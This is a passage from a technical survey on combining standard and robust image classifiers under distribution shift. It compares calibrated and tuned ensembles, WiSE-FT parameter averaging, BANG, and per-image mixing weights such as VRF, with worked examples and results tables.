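When an ensemble adds logits, calibrating it amounts to choosing a mixing weight, so tuning and calibration search the same set of combinations. With $s$ and $r$ again standing for the standard and robust models' logits, the calibrated sum is

$$\frac{s}{T_{\mathrm{std}}} + \frac{r}{T_{\mathrm{rob}}} = \left(\frac{1}{T_{\mathrm{std}}} + \frac{1}{T_{\mathrm{rob}}}\right)\bigl[\,w s + (1-w)\,r\,\bigr], \qquad w = \frac{T_{\mathrm{rob}}}{T_{\mathrm{std}} + T_{\mathrm{rob}}}.$$

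The factor in front is positive and the same for every class, so it can't change which class has the highest score. Only the ratio of the temperatures matters, so temperatures of 8 and 2 give the same weight, 0.2, as the 4 and 1 in the earlier example. Every weight strictly between 0 and 1 corresponds to some ratio. A plain ensemble, with both temperatures at 1, has a weight of 0.5. For logits, the two methods therefore differ only in how they choose $w$.

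A mixing weight and a temperature are no longer equivalent when the ensemble averages probabilities, because a probability can't exceed 1 however large the logits are. Suppose there are two classes and the standard model has a weight of 0.4. Even if the standard model is certain of class A, the ensemble picks class B whenever the robust model gives B a probability $q$ above about 83%, because the average for B, $0.6q$, is then above one half. The mixing weight limits how much a model can contribute on any input, while a temperature changes how quickly its confidence grows with its logits. One could calibrate the models first and then tune the weight, but Kumar and colleagues did not test the two steps together.

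### Tuned and calibrated ensembles on the same 14 tests

Tuned and calibrated ensembles have nearly the same accuracy on in-distribution (ID) data. Across the datasets of Kumar and colleagues, tuned ensembles averaged 90.1% when combining probabilities and 90.3% when combining logits, compared with 90.0% for the calibrated ensemble.

The reported accuracies under shift are 72.1% for tuned ensembles and 74.7% for calibrated ones, but the first comes from averaging logits and the second from averaging probabilities. Calibrated ensembles are still more accurate when both use the same method, by 2.9 points with probabilities (74.7% vs. 71.8%) and 2.3 points with logits (74.4% vs. 72.1%).

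The next table lists the tests in order, from the one where tuning did worst to the one where it did best. All of them average the two models' probabilities. The second column shows how many percentage points more accurate the standard model is than the robust one on ID data.

| Test | Standard model's ID lead | Tuned, OOD | Calibrated, OOD | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-R | 13.3 | 64.0% | 77.9% | −13.9 |
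| CivilComments | 6.5 | 61.5% | 71.8% | −10.3 |
| ImageNet-Sketch | 13.3 | 45.5% | 52.3% | −6.8 |
| Cropland | 0.2 | 86.8% | 91.3% | −4.5 |
| MNLI | 1.4 | 69.4% | 73.2% | −3.8 |
| CIFAR-10 to STL-10 | 5.4 | 85.0% | 87.3% | −2.3 |
| Landcover | 4.2 | 58.7% | 60.8% | −2.1 |
| Entity-30 | 2.9 | 62.8% | 64.7% | −1.9 |
| iWildCam | 0.6 | 65.3% | 66.3% | −1.0 |
| ImageNet-V2 | 13.3 | 72.6% | 73.2% | −0.6 |
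| Living-17 | −0.1 | 81.6% | 82.2% | −0.6 |
| CelebA | −4.1 | 77.6% | 77.6% | 0.0 |
| DomainNet | −5.3 | 86.9% | 86.1% | +0.8 |
| Waterbirds | −4.9 | 88.1% | 81.1% | +7.0 |

Tuning wins or ties on only three tests, and on all three the robust model is clearly more accurate even on ID data, so choosing the weight by validation accuracy favors the model that also does better under the shift. On Waterbirds, the tuned ensemble scores 93.2% ID and 88.1% OOD, exactly the same as the robust model, so the search probably gave the standard model no weight. On CivilComments, by contrast, the standard model leads by 6.5 points on ID data, and the tuned ensemble ends up close to it. The ensemble's OOD accuracy is 61.5%, compared with 56.8% for the standard model and 84.2% for the robust model.

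These exceptions do little to help a builder who faces a real trade-off. If the robust model is better on both kinds of data, the builder can see its ID lead on the validation set and has much less need for a combination. On the seven natural shifts where the standard model is better ID and the robust model is better OOD, the tuned ensemble always matched or beat the standard model's ID accuracy, a slightly better result than the calibrated ensemble's. But it matched the robust model's OOD accuracy only on iWildCam, while the calibrated ensemble did so on all seven shifts. Averaging logits raised the tuned ensemble's count from one to three.

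For image classifiers facing natural shifts, the relevant average leaves out the three tests with a reversed spurious feature and Landcover, whose inputs are time series. Ten tests remain:

| Average OOD accuracy on ten natural image tests | Probabilities | Logits |
|---|---|---|
| Tuned ensemble | 72.8% | 73.4% |
| Plain ensemble | 74.8% | 74.3% |
| Calibrated ensemble | **75.9%** | 75.4% |

The robust model alone averages about 73.5% on these tests. Tuning the weight did no better than that, and did worse than leaving the weight at one half.

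The size of the calibrated ensemble's lead over the tuned one depends heavily on the CLIP pair of models. ImageNet-R and ImageNet-Sketch account for two thirds of the lead, and both results come from a single mixing weight chosen once for that pair. If the three ImageNet tests count as one, the lead falls from 3.1 points to 2.1. The 4.5-point lead on Cropland is also uncertain, because the OOD accuracy of both the standard model and the tuned ensemble varied widely between training runs. The tuned ensemble's uncertainty there is 5.5 points, against 0.8 for the calibrated ensemble. It is more certain that calibration does better than by how much, because it is ahead on all seven trade-off tests with both probabilities and logits, though its lead on iWildCam with logits is only 0.1 points.

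### Why validation accuracy is a weak guide

On new ImageNet photos, the tuned ensemble scored 82.3% and the plain ensemble 82.1%, so tuning chose a slightly better weight by the criterion it used. But that weight lowered accuracy on ImageNet-R from 77.5% to 64.0%.

A difference of 0.2 points is a single image in a validation set of 500. With an accuracy near 82%, the standard error of a score on 500 images is

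$$\sqrt{\frac{0.82 \times 0.18}{500}} \approx 1.7 \text{ points}.$$

This overstates the problem, because the builder scores every weight on the same images, and two nearby weights give the same answer on most of them. Only the images that exactly one of the two weights gets right affect the comparison. If there are 25 such images and the two weights are equally good, chance alone will typically separate their scores by about $\sqrt{25} = 5$ images, or one point. That is still five times the difference between the tuned and plain ensembles.

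Searching over more weights adds a further bias. The weight with the highest validation score usually owes part of that score to luck, so the score tends to exceed its true accuracy. In *Robust Satisficing Ensemble*, Cetinkaya, Agirman and Tekin (2026) call this the "optimizer's curse" and point out that it affects ensemble weights even when the data don't shift.

Calibration can set the mixing weight more precisely with the same 500 examples. As the temperature changes, a model's average confidence changes smoothly and usually by a lot. In the earlier binary search example, confidence fell from 90% to 70% as the temperature rose from 1 to 2. At that rate, an error of 1.7 points in the measured accuracy shifts the fitted temperature by less than 0.1. If the temperatures were 1.5 for the standard model and 1 for the robust one, such an error would change the equivalent mixing weight for logits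 from 0.40 to about 0.39. Validation accuracy, by contrast, changes only when a prediction flips between right and wrong, and over a wide range of weights the gains and losses nearly cancel.

### Different best weights for familiar and shifted data

More validation images would reduce the noise, but they wouldn't make the best ID weight the best OOD weight. Zhu, Cui and Zhang (2024), in *Robust Fine-tuning of Zero-shot Models via Variance Reduction*, measured both. They averaged the probabilities from zero-shot CLIP and the fine-tuned version that Wortsman and colleagues released, trying eleven mixing weights. Their OOD tests included ImageNet-V2, ImageNet-R and ImageNet-Sketch, as well as ImageNet-A (photos that earlier networks misclassified) and ObjectNet (objects shown against varied backgrounds and from varied angles).

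| Weight on the fine-tuned model | ImageNet (ID) | Average of five OOD tests | ImageNet-R |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 68.3% | 58.4% | 77.6% |
| 0.2 | 75.4% | 61.1% | 79.2% |
| 0.3 | 78.6% | **61.8%** | **79.3%** |
| 0.4 | 81.0% | 61.6% | 78.6% |
| 0.5 | **82.2%** | 60.2% | 76.7% |
| 0.6 | 82.1% | 58.1% | 73.8% |
| 0.8 | 81.6% | 55.1% | 68.3% |
| 1 | 81.3% | 53.7% | 65.6% |

ID accuracy peaks at a weight of 0.5 and average OOD accuracy at 0.3. Choosing 0.5 lowers OOD accuracy by 1.6 points from its peak, and choosing 0.3 lowers ID accuracy by 3.6 points. The two optima are further apart on CIFAR-10 and STL-10, where Zhu and colleagues found that the best weight was 0.7 for ID accuracy and 0.3 for OOD accuracy. There, choosing 0.7 reduces OOD accuracy by 2.0 points, and choosing 0.3 reduces ID accuracy by 2.7 points.

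The shape of the ID curve makes a noisy search riskier than these losses suggest. Reducing the weight from 0.5 to 0.3 lowers ID accuracy by 3.6 points, which is often detectable even with a small validation set. Raising it from 0.5 to 0.8 lowers ID accuracy by only 0.6 points, or three images in 500, but reduces average OOD accuracy by 5.1 points. A search that misses the ID optimum will therefore tend to choose a weight too close to the fine-tuned model, where accuracy under shift suffers more. The large loss on ImageNet-R in Kumar and colleagues' experiments looks like the result of a weight well above 0.5, though their fine-tuned model was different and its ID curve may have peaked at a higher weight.

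Tuning doesn't always go wrong in this way. When Zhu and colleagues picked the weight by ID validation accuracy, they got 0.5, the same weight as a plain ensemble, so tuning neither helped nor hurt with that pair of models. Of their eleven weights, 0.5 is also the only one at which the combination beats both the fine-tuned model on ImageNet and the zero-shot model on the OOD average.

The best weight also differs between the OOD datasets. It is 0.5 for ImageNet-V2, 0.2 for ImageNet-A and 0.3 for the other three. This follows the pattern of the individual models, since the fine-tuned model is the better of the two on ImageNet-V2 and far worse on ImageNet-A. A builder who knew the shift in advance could set the weight accordingly. Some builders choose the weight using the test benchmarks themselves, which *ZooClaw-FashionSigLIP2* (2026) calls standard practice for averaging CLIP's parameters,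 but those data are unavailable when the shift is unknown.

A more cautious way to tune the weight is to treat small differences in validation accuracy as ties and choose the lowest tied weight. With a tolerance of one point, this rule would select 0.5 from the ImageNet curve even if 0.8 scored slightly higher on the validation set by chance. It requires knowing which model is robust, but no OOD data. Kumar and colleagues didn't test this rule, and it would still not go as low as 0.3, where ID accuracy is visibly lower.

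### Selecting with familiar data in recent work

The same difficulty arises whenever a builder uses ID accuracy to select a mixing weight, a training setting or a whole model. *On Data Scaling in Tabular ML* (2026) compared ID and OOD validation data for choosing training settings and deciding when to stop training, using tabular data rather than images. With small training sets, the choice of validation data made little difference to OOD accuracy. With larger ones, selecting on ID data could keep improving ID performance while OOD performance got worse, most clearly for neural networks predicting weather, flight delays and cooking times. If image classifiers behave similarly, more training data will not make ID validation a safer guide.

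However, *Scalable Evaluation and Neural Models for Compositional Generalization* (2025) found that accuracy on held-out ID data was usually the best of three ways to select a model for unfamiliar combinations of familiar attributes. The other two were accuracy on one held-out combination and a weighted mix of both accuracies. One combination may be too narrow a sample to represent all the others, so a little OOD data isn't automatically better than none. Even so, ID accuracy can be a poor guide, since the models it selected scored on average 9.3 points below the best available choice.

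A standard statistical correction is to reweight the validation examples. *Benchmarking uncertainty quantification for engineering regression under graded distribution shift* (2026) describes the method, which multiplies the loss on each validation example $x$ by

$$\frac{p_{\mathrm{ood}}(x)}{p_{\mathrm{id}}(x)},$$

the ratio of how common such inputs are after the shift to how common they are before it. If night-time photos are 10% of the validation set and will be 40% of the test set, each one counts four times. The average then estimates the loss on the shifted data, provided the relation between inputs and labels stays the same. But the ratio requires knowledge of the shifted inputs, usually from unlabelled examples. It also fails when the shift brings in something entirely new, because no reweighting of photos can show how a classifier will do on sketches.

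Cetinkaya and colleagues keep to ID data but change what the search optimises. Their method doesn't look for the weights with the lowest loss on the reference data. It sets a level of loss $\tau$ that the builder can accept, and looks for the weights whose loss rises most slowly above that level as the data move away from the reference. For an ensemble with weights $w$, they define its fragility as the smallest $\kappa \ge 0$ such that

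$$R(w, q) \le \tau + \kappa\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(q \,\|\, q_{\mathrm{ref}}) \quad \text{for every } q.$$

Here $q$ is a possible set of class frequencies, $q_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the class frequencies in the reference data, and $R(w,q)$ is the average loss when the classes have frequencies $q$. $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far apart two distributions are.

Suppose two classes are equally common in the reference data. One weighting has losses of 0.10 and 0.30 on them, averaging 0.20, and another has losses of 0.20 and 0.22, averaging 0.21. Ordinary tuning picks the first weighting because its average loss is lower. If the builder can accept a loss of 0.25, the second weighting has a fragility of zero, because its loss stays below 0.25 however the class frequencies change. The first weighting's loss exceeds 0.25 once the harder class makes up more than three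 quarters of the data.

In their experiments on text, this method was more accurate under shift than several established robust training methods, including group DRO. The tests covered changes in class frequencies and natural shifts between subgroups and over time. However, the definition of fragility only considers changes in how common each class is. It assumes that the examples within a class stay the same, but a shift from photos to sketches changes them. It is therefore unclear how well the method would choose between a standard and a robust image classifier.

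The mixture can also be set without validation data. *Model soups need only one ingredient* (2026) does this for CLIP by computing mixing coefficients from the pretrained and fine-tuned parameters, with separate coefficients for different parts of each layer. On the smaller ViT-B/32 model, the resulting network was more accurate than the fine-tuned one on ImageNet and on all five of its shifted versions. Because the method doesn't maximise a validation score, that score can't bias the mixture towards the model that does better on familiar data.

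## Averaging the parameters of the two networks

The best-known version of parameter averaging is WiSE-FT (weight-space ensembling for fine-tuning), which Wortsman and colleagues introduced for CLIP. They keep a copy of the zero-shot model, fine-tune the model on the task, and then average each parameter across the two networks. With $\theta_{\mathrm{zs}}$ for the zero-shot parameters, $\theta_{\mathrm{ft}}$ for the fine-tuned ones and $w$ for the mixing weight, the new network has the parameters

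$$\theta_w = (1-w)\,\theta_{\mathrm{zs}} + w\,\theta_{\mathrm{ft}}.$$

This network costs half as much to run as an output ensemble, and trying another value of $w$ requires no further training.

The equally weighted average of the two ViT-B/16 networks scored 81.7% on ImageNet, against 81.3% for the fine-tuned network. It averaged 63.0% on the five shifted versions of ImageNet, against 58.1% for the zero-shot model, so it met both targets. A larger CLIP model also met both, with 86.8% against 86.2% on ImageNet and 76.9% against 73.3% under shift. For the larger model, equal averaging also raised accuracy on familiar data by 0.6 to 2.8 points on each of the seven datasets that Wortsman and colleagues tried.

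They recommend $w = 0.5$ when the builder knows nothing about the shift, but this weight doesn't suit every model. They also tested ALIGN and BASIC-L, two image-text models similar to CLIP. At $w = 0.5$, ALIGN scored 1.9 points below its fine-tuned version on ImageNet, and BASIC-L scored 0.7 points below its zero-shot version under shift. ALIGN needed a weight of at least 0.85 to meet both targets, while BASIC-L needed one between about 0.2 and 0.4.

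Wortsman and colleagues found that averaging gave better combinations of ID and OOD accuracy than limiting fine-tuning through lower learning rates, shorter training, early stopping or a penalty for moving away from the zero-shot parameters. The only alternative that matched it also averaged parameters, by keeping a running average during training.

### Why the two networks have to be related

The earlier two-parameter network, which multiplies its input by $b$ and then by $v$, shows when averaging is safe. Its output for an input of 1 is $vb$. If a second network has parameters $v'$ and $b'$, the average of the two outputs and the output of the averaged network differ by

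$$\frac{vb + v'b'}{2} - \frac{v+v'}{2}\cdot\frac{b+b'}{2} = \frac{(v'-v)(b'-b)}{4}.$$

Suppose both parameters start at 1 and fine-tuning moves them to 1.2 and 1.1. The original network outputs 1 and the fine-tuned network outputs 1.32, for an average of 1.16. The network with averaged parameters outputs 1.155. The gap is only 0.005 because it depends on the product of the two parameter changes, which are both small. For the two equivalent networks in the earlier example, with parameters (1, 1) and (−1, −1), both changes are −2 and the gap is 1.

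Real networks have millions of parameters and nonlinear layers, so whether the changes are small enough has to be tested by experiment. Averaging two networks trained from separate random starting points usually produces one that does no better than guessing. Wortsman and colleagues measured accuracy along the straight line between the parameters of CLIP and those of its fine-tuned version. On ImageNet and its five shifted versions, accuracy was never lower than the average of the two models' accuracies, weighted in the same way as the parameters. Earlier researchers had found a similar line of low error between two networks fine-tuned from the same starting point, but nobody has fully explained it.

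If fine-tuning changes only the last layer, averaging the two networks' parameters is exactly the same as averaging their logits, because the logits are proportional to the parameters that differ.

The parameters of two networks with different architectures can't be averaged, because a parameter in one has no counterpart in the other. Their outputs can still be averaged. Wortsman and colleagues averaged the outputs of zero-shot CLIP with those of two EfficientNets, which have a different architecture and which other researchers had trained independently. This raised the EfficientNets' OOD accuracy by 13.6 and 6.9 points without lowering their ImageNet accuracy. Parameter averaging is also impossible for some of the pairs in Kumar and colleagues' experiments. On Cropland, for instance, the standard model takes location coordinates as input and the robust model doesn't, so their first layers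 don't match.

A network trained only on images has no zero-shot version to average, because its last layer can't be built from class names. *Benchmarking Low-Shot Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts* (2023) instead trains a last layer on the frozen network, fine-tunes the whole network from there, and averages the parameters from before and after fine-tuning.

Averaging may not work even for networks with a shared starting point if fine-tuning moves the parameters too far. *Masked Images Are Counterfactual Samples for Robust Fine-tuning* (2023) suggests that its own fine-tuning method may take CLIP out of the region that contains the pretrained network and most networks fine-tuned in the usual way. As an alternative to averaging, it trains the new network to imitate the outputs of a WiSE-FT teacher model.

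### How two wrong predictions can average to a right one

An ensemble can help when one model is right and the other is wrong. In *Spurious Feature Diversification Improves Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, Lin, Tan and colleagues (2023) found that WiSE-FT also correctly classifies many pictures that both models get wrong. These pictures were much more common, especially under shift, than pictures that both models get right and the averaged network gets wrong, which made up only about 0.5% of each test set.

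Their explanation is that the two models rely on different spurious features. Suppose a classifier has to tell dogs, cows and camels apart. In the training pictures, dogs are black and stand on floors, cows are spotted and stand on grass, and camels are brown and stand on sand. Both models use the animal's shape, which is reliable, but one also uses the background and the other also uses the fur. The test picture shows a brown dog on grass:

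| Logits | Dog | Cow | Camel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model using shape and background | 0.4 | **0.6** | 0 |
| Model using shape and fur | 0.4 | 0 | **0.6** |
| Average | **0.4** | 0.3 | 0.3 |

The grass biases the first model toward one wrong class, and the fur biases the second toward a different one. Averaging halves each error and keeps the evidence from shape.

Lin and colleagues turn this into a probability model with three classes. Each classifier has two reliable features and three spurious ones, and the two classifiers share no features. Every feature adds one point to the class it indicates. After the shift, each spurious feature has a probability $p$ of breaking, in which case it indicates one of the three classes at random. With $p = 0.9$, it has a 30% chance of indicating each wrong class.

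In a single model, a wrong class wins outright only if all three spurious features indicate it. This happens for one of the two wrong classes with probability $2 \times 0.3^3 = 5.4\%$. The combined model has four reliable features and six spurious ones, so a wrong class wins outright only if all six spurious features indicate it, or if five do and the sixth indicates the other wrong class. The probability of this is $2 \times 7 \times 0.3^6 = 1.0\%$. Ties cause further errors in both cases. In simulations that included ties, accuracy rose from 86.6% for one model to 97.4% for the combination.

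The calculation assumes that the spurious features fail independently of one another under a shift. Kumar and colleagues' proof instead assumes that the two models' outputs are independent on familiar data.

To test the idea on trained networks, Lin and colleagues built MultiColorMNIST, a set of handwritten digits surrounded by 32 coloured patches. In training, the digit determines the colour of every patch. At test time, each patch takes a random colour with probability $p$. At $p = 0.80$, two networks with different random starting points scored 48.6% and 49.3% alone and 55.3% together. An ensemble of 16 reached 64.9%. By blacking out patches one at a time, Lin and colleagues found that each network relied on only some of them and the pair relied on more.

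In a control version, all 32 patches in a picture have the same colour, so there is only one spurious feature to learn. The two networks scored 27.9% and 28.1%, and the pair scored 27.9%. Combining 16 networks didn't help either. A classifier that used only colour would score 28%, because the colour is still right in 20% of pictures and is chosen at random from ten colours in the rest, where it is right a tenth of the time. The networks had apparently ignored the digit's shape, and averaging can't help when every model makes the same mistake.

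The two versions together give good evidence that different spurious features can make an ensemble more accurate. They are weaker evidence about WiSE-FT, because Lin and colleagues had no suitable pretrained network for these artificial pictures and so averaged outputs rather than parameters. Both networks were also standard models, so the experiment gives little evidence about what a robust model adds.

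### Parameter averaging against output averaging

Zhu and colleagues' output averages in the previous section come from the same networks, so the two methods can be compared closely. The OOD columns are averages over the five shifted versions of ImageNet.

| Weight on the fine-tuned model | Averaged parameters, ID | Averaged probabilities, ID | Averaged parameters, OOD | Averaged probabilities, OOD |
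|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 68.3% | 68.3% | 58.1% | 58.4% |
| 0.2 | 76.4% | 75.4% | 62.5% | 61.1% |
| 0.4 | 80.5% | 81.0% | **63.5%** | 61.6% |
| 0.5 | 81.7% | **82.2%** | 63.0% | 60.2% |
| 0.6 | 82.4% | 82.1% | 61.9% | 58.1% |
| 0.8 | **82.5%** | 81.6% | 58.9% | 55.1% |
| 1 | 81.3% | 81.3% | 53.8% | 53.7% |

With equal weights, averaging the parameters gives 0.5 points lower accuracy on ImageNet than averaging the probabilities, but 2.8 points higher accuracy under distribution shift. Changing the weight wouldn't close the gap under shift, because averaging the probabilities reaches at most 61.8% there, at a weight of 0.3.

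Parameter averaging also works well over a wider range of weights. At every weight from 0.5 to 0.8, it beats the fine-tuned model on ImageNet and the zero-shot model on the OOD average, whereas averaging probabilities does so only at 0.5. Choosing the weight by ID accuracy is therefore less risky with parameter averaging. This would select a weight of about 0.7, where OOD accuracy is 60.6%, 2.4 points below the result at 0.5 but still above the zero-shot model.

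These results are for uncalibrated probabilities and a single pair of networks. Wortsman and colleagues compared averaging parameters with averaging raw logits, and described both as giving a good trade-off.

To explain the difference, Lin and colleagues treat a network as two steps, where the first selects features and the second turns them into class scores. A feature that both models use counts twice in each combined step, so parameter averaging gives it a weight of 4, while adding the outputs gives it a weight of 2. A feature that only one model uses has a weight of 1 either way. Parameter averaging therefore emphasises shared features, which helps if those features are mostly reliable. In one simulation, the models shared four of their five reliable features and one of their 20 spurious features. Parameter averaging scored 99.9% and output averaging 98.9%.

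Lin and colleagues conjecture that the features real models share are mostly reliable. They argue that reliable features are few, so two models are likely to find the same ones, while spurious features are so numerous that two models will often pick different ones. As a partial test, they compared the two kinds of averaging on CLIP and its ImageNet-tuned version, using tasks unrelated to ImageNet, such as recognising car models and textures. Fine-tuning on ImageNet should teach few reliable features for those tasks, so the two models should have little of value to share. Parameter averaging lost its advantage on those tasks, as their explanation predicts. But the tasks differ from ImageNet in many other ways, and nobody can yet list the features a large network uses, so the explanation is plausible but not established.

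### When the fine-tuned model dominates

Errors cancel only if both models contribute on a similar scale. In the probability model above, suppose one classifier is overconfident, so each of its features counts six times as much. If its three spurious features all indicate the same wrong class, that class scores 18. The true class can score at most 17, with 12 from the overconfident model's reliable features, 2 from the other model's reliable features, and 3 from the other model's spurious features if they are all right. With equal scales, the true class would have won 7 to 3.

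Lin and colleagues found this kind of imbalance in CLIP. On ImageNet-A, the fine-tuned model classified 37% of pictures correctly but averaged over 70% confidence, while the zero-shot model was well calibrated. On some tests, including ImageNet-R, the averaged network did worse than the better of the two original models on the pictures that exactly one of them got right. Its overall gain came from the pictures that both got wrong.

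Wortsman and colleagues had reported more encouraging results. The zero-shot model had the larger gap between its top two logits under shift, and the fine-tuned model had the larger gap on ImageNet, so each tended to prevail where it was more accurate. However, they had fine-tuned only the last layer. Full fine-tuning changes far more parameters and seems to produce much more overconfidence.

Temperature scaling can't fix this directly, because it divides a network's final logits, while parameter averaging combines the networks' weights at every layer, before any logits are computed. The nearest equivalent is to shrink the fine-tuned model's last layer, which leaves the scale of the earlier layers unchanged. When Lin and colleagues tried this, average OOD accuracy stayed at 63.0%. They also object that a temperature fitted on ID data leaves the fine-tuned model overconfident under shift,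 which is a problem for output averaging too.

Their own method, BANG (balanced averaging), uses two standard techniques during fine-tuning to prevent the overconfidence. Label smoothing trains the network towards, for example, 90% confidence in the right class instead of 100%, and spreads the rest over the other classes. Mixup trains it on blends of two pictures, with the labels blended in the same proportion. The builder then averages the resulting network with the zero-shot model as usual.

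| Change to fine-tuning | Fine-tuned model, OOD | Averaged network, OOD | Averaged network, ID |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (WiSE-FT) | 53.8% | 63.0% | 81.7% |
| Label smoothing | 54.3% | 63.9% | 82.1% |
| Mixup | 56.8% | 64.7% | 81.5% |
| Both | 56.6% | **64.9%** | 81.6% |

The gain of 1.9 points cost almost nothing on ImageNet. About 60% of it came from ImageNet-A, where accuracy rose from 52.2% to 58.2%.

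Mixup also made the fine-tuned model more accurate, so the gain might have little to do with confidence. Lin and colleagues checked this by scaling down the ordinary fine-tuned model's parameters in the average, which raised OOD accuracy to 64.1%, recovering 1.1 points of the 1.9-point gain. They took this as confirmation that scale was the problem. But their rescaling amounts to running WiSE-FT with a lower mixing weight, between 0.2 and 0.5, and choosing the best one on each OOD test set. Choosing the best weight in that range for each test from Wortsman and colleagues' published results gives nearly the same figure, 63.9%. The check therefore shows that the fine-tuned model had too much influence on some tests, but not that overconfidence was the cause.

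The label smoothing results are better evidence. With a smoothing level of 5%, the fine-tuned model was slightly less accurate under shift than the ordinary one (53.6% against 53.8%), but averaging it with the zero-shot model gave 63.6%, which was 0.6 points higher than the average using the ordinary one. This gain is small, but a more accurate fine-tuned model can't explain it. Ordinary image changes such as flips and rotations, which didn't reduce overconfidence, added only 0.1 points.

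BANG is less convenient than calibrating an output ensemble, because the builder has to control the fine-tuning and can't start from two finished models.

### A poor zero-shot model

WiSE-FT moves the fine-tuned network's parameters back towards the pretrained ones, which makes sense only if the pretrained network is good at the task. Aminbeidokhti, Medeiros and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Robust and Efficient Finetuning of Vision Foundation Models via Implicit Ensembling* while developing GMixout, a fine-tuning method that averages parameters during training. On DomainNet, where zero-shot CLIP is already strong, equal averaging raised OOD accuracy from 60.2% to 68.9% for a model fine-tuned on photos, and from 62.4% to 75.2% for one fine-tuned on sketches. Both averaged models also beat the zero-shot model.

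On iWildCam, the collection of photos from automatic wildlife cameras, averaging lowered the macro F1 of all seven fine-tuning methods tested, both at familiar cameras and at new ones. Macro F1 is a score from 0 to 100 that balances missed animals against false identifications and counts every species equally. Zero-shot CLIP is poor at this task, probably because the photos are unlike most captioned web images.

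Yet Wortsman and colleagues had found a clear benefit on the same dataset:

| Macro F1 on iWildCam | Zero-shot | Fine-tuned | Equal average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wortsman and colleagues, ID | 15.1 | 52.1 | **55.8** |
| Wortsman and colleagues, OOD | 15.5 | 39.9 | **46.1** |
| Aminbeidokhti and colleagues, ID | 11.5 | **46.5** | 38.6 |
| Aminbeidokhti and colleagues, OOD | 12.7 | **36.4** | 31.1 |

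The zero-shot models were about equally bad, so a poor zero-shot model can't be the whole explanation. Wortsman and colleagues used a larger version of CLIP and a different training recipe, and either difference could matter. Fine-tuning may have moved the smaller network's parameters further from their starting point, where averaging becomes less reliable. A task unlike anything in the pretraining data is likely to require large parameter changes, so averaging should be riskiest on such tasks.

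This failure is at least easy to detect before any shift occurs. The averaged network lost nearly eight points on familiar cameras, which a builder would see by comparing it with the fine-tuned model on ID validation data.

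## Giving each image its own mixing weight

A fixed mixing weight combines the two models in the same proportion for every image, but the models have different strengths. Fine-tuned CLIP has trained on labelled photos of newts and can tell similar species apart, while zero-shot CLIP has trained on captioned web images that include many cartoons. An ideal combination would rely on fine-tuned CLIP for a photo of a newt and on zero-shot CLIP for a cartoon of a dog. No single weight does both, so the best fixed weight for ImageNet differs from the best one for its shifted versions.

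*DaWin* (Oh, Li and colleagues, 2024) used the test labels to estimate the possible gain. It averaged the parameters of zero-shot CLIP ViT-B/32 and a fine-tuned version. A single weight tuned on ID validation data gave an average accuracy of 51.0% on the five shifted versions of ImageNet. Choosing the best weight for each test set raised this to 55.0%, and giving each image its own weight, based on how much probability each model gave to the correct label, raised it to 60.6%. The last figure is too optimistic as a target, because the per-image weights favour whichever model is right and so contain information about the correct label. In practice, a method has to estimate which model to trust without the label.

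### Distance from the zero-shot model's failures

Variance Reduction Fine-tuning (VRF), the method of Zhu and colleagues, makes this guess using only ID data. It starts from a zero-shot model and an ordinary fine-tuned one, and needs no further training:

1. Run both models on the training images, and keep the images that the fine-tuned model gets right and the zero-shot model gets wrong. For each one, store the features that the fine-tuned model's image encoder computes. This is the zero-shot failure set.
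2. For a new image, compute the same features and measure the distance $d$ to the $k$-th nearest member of the set, where $k$ is 0.1% of the set's size. CLIP scales its features to length 1, so $d$ lies between 0 and 2.
3. Turn the distance into a weight for the fine-tuned model with a sigmoid, an S-shaped curve between 0 and 1:

$$w(x) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{(d(x)-a)/b}}.$$

4. Average the two models' probabilities with weights $w(x)$ and $1 - w(x)$.

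The constant $a$ is the distance at which both models count equally, and $b$ controls how gradually the weight changes around it. Using the $k$-th neighbour instead of the nearest one makes the distance less sensitive to a single mislabelled training image. ImageNet has about 1.3 million training images and the zero-shot model misclassifies roughly a third of them, so the failure set could hold around 400,000 images and $k$ could be near 400. Searching this set takes about 1.8 milliseconds per image.

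With $a = 1.5$ and $b = 0.6$, an image at distance 0.9 has $(0.9 - 1.5)/0.6 = -1$, and its weight is $1/(1 + e^{-1}) = 0.73$. Suppose there are two classes, and the fine-tuned model gives class A a probability of 90% while the zero-shot model gives it 15%. The prediction then depends on the distance:

| Distance to the failure set | Weight on the fine-tuned model | Average for class A | Prediction |
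|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.73 | 69.8% | A |
| 1.5 | 0.50 | 52.5% | A |
| 1.62 | 0.45 | 48.8% | B |

Zhu and colleagues report distances from about 0.40 to 1.63. The closest images mostly show animals from finely divided categories, such as newts and butterflies, and the furthest are tattoos, cartoons and sketches. With these constants, the weight varies only between about 0.86 and 0.45, so the fine-tuned model keeps nearly half the weight even on a cartoon. This narrow range can be enough, because a small change in weight can reverse the prediction when two confident models disagree.

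Distance has to be measured to the failure set rather than to all the training data. The zero-shot model is right on most ImageNet photos, so an image's closeness to the average training photo does little to predict which model will do better on it. When Zhu and colleagues measured distance to all the training images, the fine-tuned model's relative accuracy first rose and then fell with distance, whereas it fell steadily when they used distance to the failure set.

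### Inverse-variance weighting

The method's name comes from a classical result about averaging noisy measurements. Treat each model's probability for a class as the true probability plus a random error, with variance $V_{\mathrm{ft}}$ for the fine-tuned model and $V_{\mathrm{zs}}$ for the zero-shot model. If the errors are independent and average to zero, the weighted average has variance

$$w^2 V_{\mathrm{ft}} + (1-w)^2 V_{\mathrm{zs}}.$$

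Setting the derivative with respect to $w$ to zero gives $wV_{\mathrm{ft}} = (1-w)V_{\mathrm{zs}}$, so the best weight is

$$w = \frac{V_{\mathrm{zs}}}{V_{\mathrm{ft}} + V_{\mathrm{zs}}}.$$

Each model's weight is thus proportional to the inverse of its variance. If $V_{\mathrm{ft}} = 0.01$ and $V_{\mathrm{zs}} = 0.04$ on some image, the best weight for the fine-tuned model is 0.8, and the weighted average has a variance of 0.008. Equal weights would give 0.0125, worse than the fine-tuned model alone.

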